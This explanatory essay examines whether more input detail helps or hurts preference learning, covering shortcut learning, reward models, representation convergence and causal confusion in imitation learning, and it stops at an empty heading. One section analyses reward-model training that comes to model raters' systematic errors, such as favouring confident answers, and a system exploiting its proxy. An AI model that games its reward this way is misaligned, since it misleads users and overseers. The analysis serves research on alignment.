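# Does more input detail help or hurt a model's grasp of what humans intend?

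## How a model learns what people want, and what counts as input detail

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what people want from evidence such as a recording of someone doing a task, a choice between two answers, a questionnaire, or a chat message. Engineers use this evidence to build a *policy*, the rule by which a system chooses its actions or answers. Chat assistants, recommendation feeds and household robots all need some form of preference learning, because nobody can write out in advance what a person would want in every case.

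*Input detail* is the amount of information a model receives about a situation or a person: how many variables, how long a history, how fine a resolution. More detail can hurt because the model has to learn from the data which details to ignore, and the data are sometimes misleading about that.

### Where the detail can go

Suppose a program books train journeys for Ana. Its designers could give it more detail about the situation, such as prices, arrival times, the seat map and which company runs the train. They could give it more detail about Ana's behaviour, such as two years of bookings instead of two weeks, and the trains she looked at but didn't book. Or they could give it more of what Ana says, from "nothing before eight, please" to a long questionnaire on how she likes to travel.

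More detail about the situation gives the program more *features*, properties that distinguish one train from another, including many Ana never noticed. More detail about her behaviour gives it more evidence of her *revealed preference*, what her choices suggest she wants. More of her words give it more evidence of her *stated preference*, what she tells people she wants. These two preferences can differ, since Ana may say she's saving money and book first class every time. To get from "she took the 9:10" to "she'd pay £12 to sleep longer", the designers need a *behavioural model*, an assumption that links wants to actions, for example that she picks the best option with some random error. If the assumption is wrong, ten times as many bookings may only raise the probability the program assigns to a wrong answer.

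### Copying, comparing, and reading about someone

The simplest way to use Ana's record is to copy what she did. Behaviour cloning, the basic form of imitation, fits a policy to pairs of a situation and what a person did in it. Its main attraction, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, is that demonstrations capture things that are hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Developers of language models do much the same in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

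The fitting procedure favours any input that helps predict the person's action, whether or not the person was acting on it. Another problem is that a robot's observations depend on its own earlier actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) centres on this loop. A slightly misaligned grasp can leave the robot facing a scene that no demonstration contains, so low error on recorded data doesn't guarantee success when the robot acts for itself.

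Comparisons ask less of people. Writing an ideal answer is slow, and for qualities like tone or politeness there may be no single correct answer to write, but most people can look at two answers and say which is better. Developers use such judgements to train a *reward model*, which assigns each answer a score r, and then use the scores to train a policy. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

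P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a real pair of answers. Someone asked two chatbots who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was true as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. That preference is one bit of information, but the answers differ in correctness, length and caution. The reward model receives each answer as a list of numbers from inside a language model (4,096 for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small one). In the simplest version, training amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two lists, so there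 are thousands of candidate reasons for every judgement. More judgements narrow them down, but only if the data includes pairs of answers for which the candidate reasons predict different preferences.

The policy then learns to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

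*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and spoken instructions alike, as choices from a set of alternatives. The probability of a choice rises exponentially with its reward. With two alternatives, this is the Bradley-Terry model. A demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done, so it provides a lot of evidence about what they want if the formula describes the person well.

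Language models can also use facts about a user without further training, if those facts are placed before the question. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, some 128,000 characters, and had it answer the questions of 19 new studies as that person would. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random answers score 0.629, the model scored 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, and 0.734 with no information about the person. The detail helped more with telling people apart. The correlation across people between the model's answers and the real ones was 0.08 with no information, 0.145 with demographics and 0.20 with the full record.

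Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Item-Mean Surrogates* and found that much of the apparent accuracy comes from predicting the average answer to each question. Once they subtracted that average, the model explained 0.10% of the remaining differences between people when given no description of them, 2.19% when given demographics and 4.44% when given the full record. Those differences aren't mostly noise, since about 61% of the variation persisted in a related survey that asked people the same questions twice. A simple regression on the same records explained 9%, so the records did contain useful information, although the regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the question being predicted.

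Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got a more positive result than Peng. They gave three models increasing shares of 500 people's answers to a long-running German household survey. Both accuracy and the ability to rank people against one another kept improving, with diminishing returns, and the best correlation was 0.59. The most likely explanation for the difference, which neither team tested, is that past answers help most when they are relevant to the questions being predicted. Kinzinger and Hartmann took their test questions from the same survey as the past answers, while Peng's participants faced entirely new studies.

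Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, come close to testing that directly. They scored people on 19 values such as achievement and tolerance, had a model give them advice on personal dilemmas, and measured the correlation between the values in the advice and the user's own ranking. The correlation was 0.13 when the model was given demographics, no better than when it was given nothing about the user. It rose to 0.29 with the full value profile and 0.37 with only the few values relevant to the dilemma. However, the short prompt also listed values to play down, so the comparison didn't test only the effect of leaving things out, and another language model scored the advice. Human readers saw a smaller change, rating the targeted values 0.19 points stronger on a six-point scale than in advice with no personalisation.

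### Shortcuts, and what breaks them

Price and arrival time are *causal features* for Ana because her choice depends on them. A *distractor feature* has no bearing on what she wants. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) make this distinction for learning from comparisons in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They point out that a distractor may still correlate with the causal features, because the two share a cause or because of how someone collected the data. If one company runs all the late-morning trains, its name will predict Ana's bookings almost as well as the departure time does.

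A program that books by company name has learned a *shortcut*, a rule that relies on a correlated feature, so it works on the training data but fails when the correlation breaks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account, defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but don't transfer to harder conditions. Its toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but drops to guessing when the shapes are moved, because it had learned their location.

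At least three rules fit those training pictures: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in the pictures shows that shape is the intended rule. A convolutional network would have avoided the location rule instead, because of an assumption built into the network rather than anything in the data.

A *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in, exposes a shortcut. For Ana, it would be a new timetable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes two common kinds. A well-known set of celebrity photographs contains very few blond men, so models trained to detect blond hair tend to use gender as a cue, which fails when the mix of people changes. In a medical dataset, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth,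 so quirks in how the first three stained their slides no longer help.

Researchers haven't settled on one formal definition of a shortcut feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that some define it by failure under distribution shift and others by whether the correlation is non-causal. A non-causal correlation that holds in every setting is a shortcut only under the second definition, because it never causes a failure. Which features count as relevant also depends on the task. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) give the example of sorting birds into land birds and water birds, where the background is a distraction if the aim is to judge the bird by its body but the relevant feature if the aim is to judge it by its habitat. Relevance is harder to settle when the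 task is to learn someone's preferences. Ana may collect loyalty points, for example, which would make the company name a causal feature. As long as one company runs all the trains at the hours she likes, her bookings can't show whether she cares about the company or only the hours, though she could say if someone asked her.

### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration, not data. Let x be the thing to predict, say how much a person wants some option, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model sees a noisy reading of x, which is x plus independent noise of variance 1. Measure error as the average squared miss. The best linear predictor halves the reading, and its error is 0.50. (Guessing 0 every time would give 1.00.)

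Adding a correlate, z, equal to x plus independent noise of variance 0.25, lowers the best predictor's error to 1/6, or about 0.17. Because z is less noisy than the reading, the predictor gives z a weight of 4/6 and the reading a weight of 1/6. Any test on fresh data from the same source will confirm the improvement.

Then the correlation breaks. z keeps its variance of 1.25 but is now unrelated to x, and the model keeps its weights. Its error is now 5/6 of x, minus 1/6 of the reading's noise, minus 4/6 of z, so the mean squared error is 25/36 + 1/36 + (16/36 × 1.25) = 1.28. That's worse than guessing 0 every time, and the predictor that doesn't use z still has a mean squared error of 0.50.

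If the designers had instead worked on getting a better reading, with noise variance 0.01, the best predictor would give z a weight of only about 0.04, and the same break would hardly matter.

| What the model sees | Error while z tracks x | Error after z comes loose |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy reading | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noisy reading and z | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Precise reading | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Precise reading and z | 0.010 | 0.013 |

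Adding z and sharpening the reading both count as more input detail, but they affect the error differently, and the effect of z depends on how often its correlation with x holds. With the noisy reading, z lowers the average error as long as the correlation breaks in fewer than 30% of cases. Adding z is dangerous because the reading is poor, which agrees with Steinmann and colleagues' report that models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

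*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) works through a similar linear case, in which one variable causes the target and another is the target plus noise. It adds a way to tell the two variables apart, which is to fit the predictor separately in settings with different noise levels. The weights change whenever the second variable is among the inputs, and only the regression on the cause alone keeps the same weight everywhere. The normal practice of pooling all the data discards this information.

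The same thing happens outside toy arithmetic. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained models to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, not their size, so the team could stretch the values without changing the correct prediction, as long as the order stayed the same. After stretching, the R² (the share of variation explained) of a model with all the standard features fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that stretching can't affect scored 0.45 both times. Features computed from ranks alone had come last on the ordinary test, but they held steady at 0.66 after stretching. When the team added the value-based features to them, the score after stretching was at most 0.25.

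People who expect richer inputs to help tend to be thinking of something like the sharper reading. They argue that with enough detail, the real structure behind the data becomes the easiest way for a model to account for all of it. People who expect richer inputs to hurt are thinking of z. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), adding information to the input made imitators worse on standard control tasks, and a driving system that can see its own dashboard may learn to brake because the brake light is on. Geirhos and colleagues add that datasets larger by orders of magnitude still contain many shortcuts. Both groups can accept the arithmetic above, but they disagree about which sort of detail the records of human behaviour mostly contain.

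## What image and language models learn from richer data, and which cues they use

Optimists about richer data expect it to do more than lower prediction error. They think a model that learns to predict enough of the world will also learn the concepts people use, including a concept of what people want, and that a little feedback is then enough to pick out that concept. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that this could work, but puts the chance at only about 10%.

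### How a model could come to represent human values

Wentworth imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything they do, so in a sense it contains their values. But nobody could use it to build a machine that pursues those values, because nothing in it marks which arrangements of molecules amount to a value. The values have no simple *embedding*, meaning a part of the model that someone could locate.

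A molecular simulation of a forest has no variable for "tree". Yet neural networks trained only to predict often develop one, in the form of a single neuron, or a direction in the activity of a few neurons, that responds to trees. This happens across different network designs and datasets. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about a thing that still matters far away from it. The exact position of a molecule in the trunk makes no detectable difference to someone across the field, because the random motion of the air in between masks its effect. A model with limited capacity represents the summary because it can't represent every molecule's position.

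A useful concept such as "tree" comes from the model's limited capacity as much as from rich data. A model with unlimited capacity could track the molecules instead and would never need the concept.

Wentworth argues that human values should be a natural abstraction too, even though they look like a jumble of drives that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. A tree is also a biological jumble, and "tree" is still a good summary of it. "Human" is a good summary in the same way, and humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns, so values should be one of the parts into which the summary divides. Wentworth gives this a 70% chance of holding for a broad class of models trained to predict. I find no stronger support for it than the analogy, which is loose. Anyone can see a branching pattern, but Wentworth concedes that researchers don't yet know what sort of mathematical object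 to look for when searching a network for values.

### The window, and the raters' mistakes

Developers then collect evidence of what people want, such as ratings, and use it to train a system that can draw on the predictive model. This evidence is only a proxy for what people want, and a system that optimises a proxy hard enough will usually exploit the difference between the two. Wentworth suggests that bad data might help. If the ratings are noisy enough, they are consistent with both real human values and the process that produced the ratings. The predictive model already has a simple embedding of human values, so the easiest way for the system to score well is to use that embedding as "a proxy for our proxy".

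For this to work, the feedback must be good enough to show that values are the relevant concept, but too poor for the system to work out how the ratings came about and model that instead. Wentworth says there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions, and puts the chance of success at 10–20% even if the simple embedding exists. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it exists gives 7–14%, or about 10% overall, which Wentworth halves for the long term. Wentworth considers the most likely failure to be that developers try things, keep whatever seems to work, and end up selecting a system that only looks as if it works.

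The best predictor of human ratings also predicts the raters' errors. If raters tend to favour confident answers, a model that accounts for this will predict new ratings better than one that only predicts which answer is right. Random errors matter little because they average out, but each additional rating gives the model more evidence of the systematic ones.

An example with invented numbers shows what the window depends on. Suppose the predictive model contains a million concepts that might explain the ratings, one of which is human values. Singling out one concept takes about 20 bits of evidence. Raters compare pairs of answers. On 95% of pairs, they choose the better answer 80% of the time. On the remaining 5%, a systematic error leads them to choose the worse answer 80% of the time. When two hypotheses make opposite predictions with 80% confidence, each rating favours the correct one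 by 1.2 bits on average.

An unrelated concept differs from human values on about half the pairs, so values gain 0.54 bits on it per rating and pull ahead after about 40 ratings. An accurate model of the raters, including their errors, differs from values on only 5% of pairs, so it gains 0.06 bits on values per rating. If it starts 60 bits behind because the system has to build it from scratch, it overtakes values after 1,000 ratings, which leaves values in the lead from about 40 ratings to about 1,000.

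If the systematic error affects 20% of pairs, the window shrinks to between about 55 and 250 ratings. If the model of the raters also starts only 10 bits behind, it takes the lead after about 40 ratings and the window disappears.

Real training doesn't weigh hypotheses this neatly, but the size of that head start seems to me to matter most. The human writing used to train a model includes a great deal about human error. People's tendency to trust confident speakers, for example, has effects far from any particular speaker, so it's a good candidate for a natural abstraction by Wentworth's definition. Richer training data could therefore make the wrong concept as easy to find as the right one.

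### Do models converge on the same concepts?

If some concepts are natural, networks that learn separately should arrive at the same ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world.

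They give three reasons to expect it. Fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the range of solutions they might reach.

They also have a proof for an idealised world, in which every event produces exactly one observation in each medium and no two events produce the same one. Consider a network that learns to tell things that occur close together from things that don't. The similarity it assigns to a and b approaches, up to a constant,

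log( P(a given b) / P(a) )

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. That quantity is the same whether the network sees pictures or words. Real captions leave most of a picture out, so the proof doesn't cover them.

Each network has its own internal coordinates, so researchers usually compare two networks by which items each treats as similar. For example, with 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, they can list the ten images closest to each image inside a vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption inside a language model. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01.

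Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. Better language models were also more similar to vision models, but the similarity score reached only 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. That is far above chance but far from a shared model of reality. The researchers leave open whether the score reflects strong agreement plus noise or mostly disagreement.

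One of their experiments tested input detail directly. They had a language model shorten long, dense image descriptions to various lengths, and measured agreement with the vision models at each length. Longer descriptions gave better agreement. This is some of the cleanest evidence for the optimistic view, since only the amount of description changed.

Based on this hypothesis, Huh and colleagues expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less and reflect them more accurately. But if the data are ratings, an accurate reflection includes the raters' mistakes.

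#### What survives calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that network size alone can raise similarity scores. Some measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities at once. With a fixed number of test items, CKA gives unrelated networks higher scores when their representations have more dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every pair of layers across two networks and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs to compare, so the best score rises by chance.

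They correct for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match their images, then repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times to find the range of scores that arise by chance. They then rescale the scores so that 0 is the level that shuffled scores exceed only 5% of the time, and 1 is still a perfect match.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the steady rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on a common overall geometry. They say this refines the original hypothesis, since a shared geometry would imply shared neighbours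 but not the reverse.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up, disputes the "local" part of that conclusion. The nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are related, while CKA also depends on how similar they are, so the two measures differ in more than scale. The researchers therefore built a large-scale measure that ignores distances. They drew each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length, and counted the links that two networks shared.

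On the same 204 pairs, shared links also increased with model capability after calibration, and their rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968. Some of that correlation is guaranteed, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Giving less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the networks produced a more informative result.

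| Credit for a shared link whose length differs by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Spanning-tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit (length ignored) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Almost none | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall in agreement is inevitable when the test gets stricter, but the tendency of more capable models to agree more also weakened, at both scales. So networks increasingly agree about which things go together, and much less about how far apart they are. This is decent evidence that many networks will learn the concept "tree". It is weaker evidence for claims that depend on degree, as claims about what people want often do. For example, a system can learn that comfort and price both matter to a traveller without learning how much comfort the traveller would give up for a lower price.

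#### Agreement about what?

None of these experiments looked at human values. Even if they had, two networks could agree and both have the wrong concept. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate the general point with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when she sees a horse in bad light. We can't tell whether the state represents only dogs, or both dogs and badly lit horses, from a record of when it occurs or from finding the same state in another brain.

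The objection about raters has the same form, with a good answer in place of the dog and a confident mistake in place of the horse. Two models might agree exactly on which answers resemble each other, and both might have learned "answers that raters like". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations are becoming aligned but calls the Platonic reading of this alignment unmotivated. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system does with a representation, which experiments on shortcuts can measure.

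### Why a network relies on one cue and not another

In the worked example earlier, the best predictor gave most of its weight to the correlate z because z was the more accurate guide in training. But supplying a more accurate causal feature does not always stop a network from relying on a correlate.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the right label in the training data. *Availability* is how easily the network can extract it from the input. A large, brightly coloured background is more available than the shape of a small bird's beak.

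To vary the two independently, they generated data with two hidden features and mixed both into a list of 100 numbers. One feature, used alone, gave the right label 90% of the time. The other was less reliable, but they multiplied its contribution to the list, which makes it more available without adding any information. They trained networks on 3,200 examples and compared how much each network relied on the amplified feature with how much the statistically best classifier would. (Some reliance is correct, since both features carry information.)

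When the features were equally reliable, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less reliable. In one set of tests, where the amplified feature was right 85% of the time and its contribution was 64 times larger, the excess reliance grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinearity was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues derived the same difference mathematically for simplified two-layer networks. Amplification doesn't affect the linear version, but the nonlinear version always relies more on whichever of two equally predictive features is more available.

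The effect also appears in images. In one experiment, the colours of a circle and a square each indicated the label, and a standard image classifier relied on the bigger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide. The same study also used Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of land birds and water birds onto land or water backgrounds. The bird itself indicated the label 99% of the time. As the background became a better guide to the label, accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird restored some of that accuracy, and so did giving the classifier less detail by removing patches of the background or taking the colour out of it.

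#### Four equally good cues

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when nothing in the training labels favours one feature over another. It adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards without knowing whether to go by colour, shape or number. The images showed simple objects in three classes, varying in colour, shape, size and orientation. In training, all four features changed together. One class might have small red squares at one angle and another larger green ellipses at a different angle, so any one feature was enough for a perfect score.

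Then they tested the networks on every combination, such as a small green ellipse. A network that uses only colour will score 100% if colour defines the correct answer and 33.3% (chance) if shape does. They ran this ten times on each of three types of network, from a different random starting point each time.

All three types of network scored near 100% on colour every time. Two of them scored at chance on the other features. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. With colour taken out of the comparison, the networks used size, whereas people usually go by shape. On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age indicated the label equally well, the networks relied most on ethnicity.

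To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated each feature's complexity by finding the smallest network that could learn to classify by it. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, and no network they tried learned it fully. If far more of the possible weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones, training will usually arrive at a simple one.

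Huh and colleagues give this same bias towards simplicity as one reason to expect models to converge on reality. I don't think the two accounts conflict. A model biased towards simple rules learns the real structure when that is the simplest thing that fits all the data, and learns a shortcut when something simpler fits. More varied data helps by ruling out the simpler wrong rules, but more detail about the same situations may just add another one, as the colour did here. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that must do many tasks well, and allow that a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts.

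Besides availability, imbalance in the training data can also cause shortcuts. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that even linear networks favour shortcuts when most training examples share the misleading pattern, as when 95% of water birds appear over water. The network learns the majority's feature faster, and that feature keeps more influence after training. But this lasting influence depended on variation within each group. In a small simulation where the examples in a group were nearly identical, the groups' relative sizes stopped affecting where the network drew its boundary. On real image datasets, they found that the shortcuts were less predictive than the intended features but more available.

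### What a network represents and what it uses

A classifier that identifies birds by the background may have learned nothing about the birds themselves, or may have learned about them but given that knowledge too little weight. The difference matters because Wentworth's argument requires only that the right concept exist somewhere in the network for feedback to select.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by retraining only the last layer of a classifier. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of those features to choose a label. They trained the classifier in the normal way, then froze the earlier layers and replaced the last one with a new layer fitted by logistic regression. For this step they used a small dataset in which every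 combination, such as water birds over land, was equally common, so the misleading correlation was absent.

They did this for two image tasks and two text tasks. "Worst group" in the table means accuracy on the combination the classifier got wrong most often.

| Task | Distractor | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
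| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Does one sentence contradict another? | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Is a comment toxic? | Mentions of a group, such as Muslims | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The features did not change, so the original network must already have represented much of what it needed without using it. Average accuracy fell because the distractors do help on ordinary data, so a developer who looked only at the average would have kept the shortcut.

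In a more extreme test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a classifier on bird pictures in which the background always matched the bird. It got only 38.4% on its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 94% without retraining. The classifier had started from a network already trained on a large general collection of photographs, which presumably helped, but they found a similar pattern without that earlier training.

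Retraining only the last layer has limits. In one test, each image stacked an easy digit above a harder picture, and the digit always matched the label. A new last layer could recover the harder feature when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but did much worse when it was the difference between cars and trucks. In another test, an ordinary classifier made 21.4% of its decisions by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images with their natural texture removed raised that share to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that giving the new classifier features from every layer significantly improves worst-group accuracy.

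Some studies had found, puzzlingly, that retraining the last layer helped even when the new data had the same imbalance as the old. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that fitting a fresh layer on unseen examples was responsible, but their experiments didn't support this. They then varied the balance of both the original and the new data, from minority groups a twentieth the size of the majority groups to groups of equal size. Retraining generally helped only when the new data were better balanced than the old, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. Earlier successes without balanced data had mostly come from methods that rebalanced the data indirectly, for instance by giving extra weight to examples the first classifier got wrong.

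Last-layer retraining is about as close as these experiments get to Wentworth's proposal, since the network already represents the right feature and a small amount of data selects it. It works, but it differs from the proposal in two ways. The labels in the small dataset are correct, so the data can't become too good, as they can at the upper edge of Wentworth's window. The researchers also knew which correlation to break. For human values, the equivalent dataset would consist of cases where what raters approve of differs from what people want, with labels that follow what people want. Whoever wrote those labels would have to avoid the errors that the ratings contain.

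## Driving and robot control with and without a record of the past

An image classifier that relies on the background fails on unusual pictures, but a policy can lead itself into unusual situations because its actions affect what it sees next. A correlation that held in every recording of a human driver may break once the policy is driving. The risk is greatest when the input includes the recent past, since what a driver did a moment ago usually predicts very well what they'll do now.

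*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, the 2019 paper by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, illustrates this with two imagined driving programs that learn to copy a driver from camera images. The first program's images show the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second program gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both programs predict the recorded driving well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

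An invented example shows why the recordings don't reveal the mistake. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second for five minutes, and the driver brakes ten times, for three seconds each. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first picture of each braking, when the light is still off, and in the first picture after it, when the light is still on. That makes 20 errors in 3,000 pictures, or 99.3% accuracy. But ten of those errors come just when the driver decided to brake. A car that follows the rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car starts braking.

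De Haan and colleagues draw the situation as a causal diagram. The previous scene and the previous action affect everything in the present scene, including the distance to a pedestrian and the brake light. Of these two, only the distance affects what the driver does next. The light still predicts the driver's action because both depend on the same recent past. Once the program is driving, its own actions replace the driver's in that past, so the light no longer predicts what the driver would do. The distance to the pedestrian is still as good a reason to brake as before. An experimenter could test whether the light affects the driver by switching it on by hand and watching for a reaction.

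### Better predictions, worse driving

The same paper tests the idea on five simulated tasks: rocking an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, the researchers trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations. One also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. The other received either random noise in place of the number or the screen without the symbol.

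With more demonstrations, the network without the previous action as input approached the expert's score. The network with the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. Both had almost no error when predicting expert actions they hadn't trained on. In Pong, the network with the previous action predicted the expert better but played worse, so choosing between them by prediction error would have meant picking the worse player.

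De Haan and colleagues cite *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, by Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), as evidence from driving. Wang's team trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames, with the game's navigation system as the expert. The policy received a view of the road from the front of the car and an overhead picture of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead picture also showed the path the car had just taken.

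| Overhead picture | Car's past path | "Perplexity" | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | Hidden | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Shown | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North at the top | Hidden | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North at the top | Shown | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

Perplexity measures how well the policy predicts the expert's actions on recordings not used in training, and lower is better. The figures given are actually the average negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action, since true perplexity is the exponential of that and can't fall below 1. A value of 0.989 means a typical probability of about 37%, and 0.834 means about 43%. The other two measures come from test drives in eight places the policy hadn't seen. If the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's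 AI took over. The distance is the average driven between these interventions, presumably in metres.

Showing the path improved the predictions but roughly doubled the collisions. Collision rates varied a lot between runs (6.49 ± 5.72 with the path and 3.38 ± 2.55 without it in the first pair), but the pattern was the same for both kinds of overhead picture.

The extra detail in the overhead picture helped. The software computes the picture from the front view, so it adds no information, but it makes positions and distances explicit. This made a causal feature easier to extract, whereas the path made it easier to tell what the driver was already doing. Wang and colleagues report that policies with both views had less than half as many collisions as earlier methods based on detecting objects.

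A policy may make this mistake even without a drawn path. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an "inertia problem". In recordings, a car stopped at a red light is nearly always still stopped a moment later. Imitators learn to associate low speed with no acceleration, so they stop too often and have trouble setting off again.

### Finding the right inputs by experiment

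De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to search for the inputs that the expert really acts on.

1. They describe each scene as a list of separate factors. For the Atari games, another network compresses each screen into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. They train one network to act on any subset of the factors. Each training example comes with a random subset, and the network receives those factors, zeros in place of the rest, and a list of which ones are switched on. Thirty factors have about a billion subsets, and the single network serves as a policy for all of them.
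3. They test the subsets. If an expert is available, they find situations where different subsets lead to very different actions and ask the expert what to do there. Otherwise they play whole games with different subsets and record the total score.
4. They fit a regression that estimates how much each factor contributes to good results, use it to choose which subsets to try next, and keep the most promising one.

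On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial games recovered most of the lost performance, and the search correctly dropped the previous action. In Pong, the search kept the ball and paddles and discarded the symbol. Asking the expert also helped on MountainCar and Hopper, but it didn't work on the Atari games. Where it helped, it took far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method in which an expert corrects a policy's own runs.

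The search needs inputs that keep the factors separate. When the researchers scrambled the MountainCar inputs so that each number mixed causes with distractors, the results got worse. A bigger obstacle to learning what people want is that trial runs need a score. Pong supplies one, but a household robot has no score for whether it did what its owner wanted, because that is what it has to learn. A reward model could supply a score, but it can also pick up distractors. The remaining option is to ask the person, which was the less reliable method in these experiments.

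### Driving without looking

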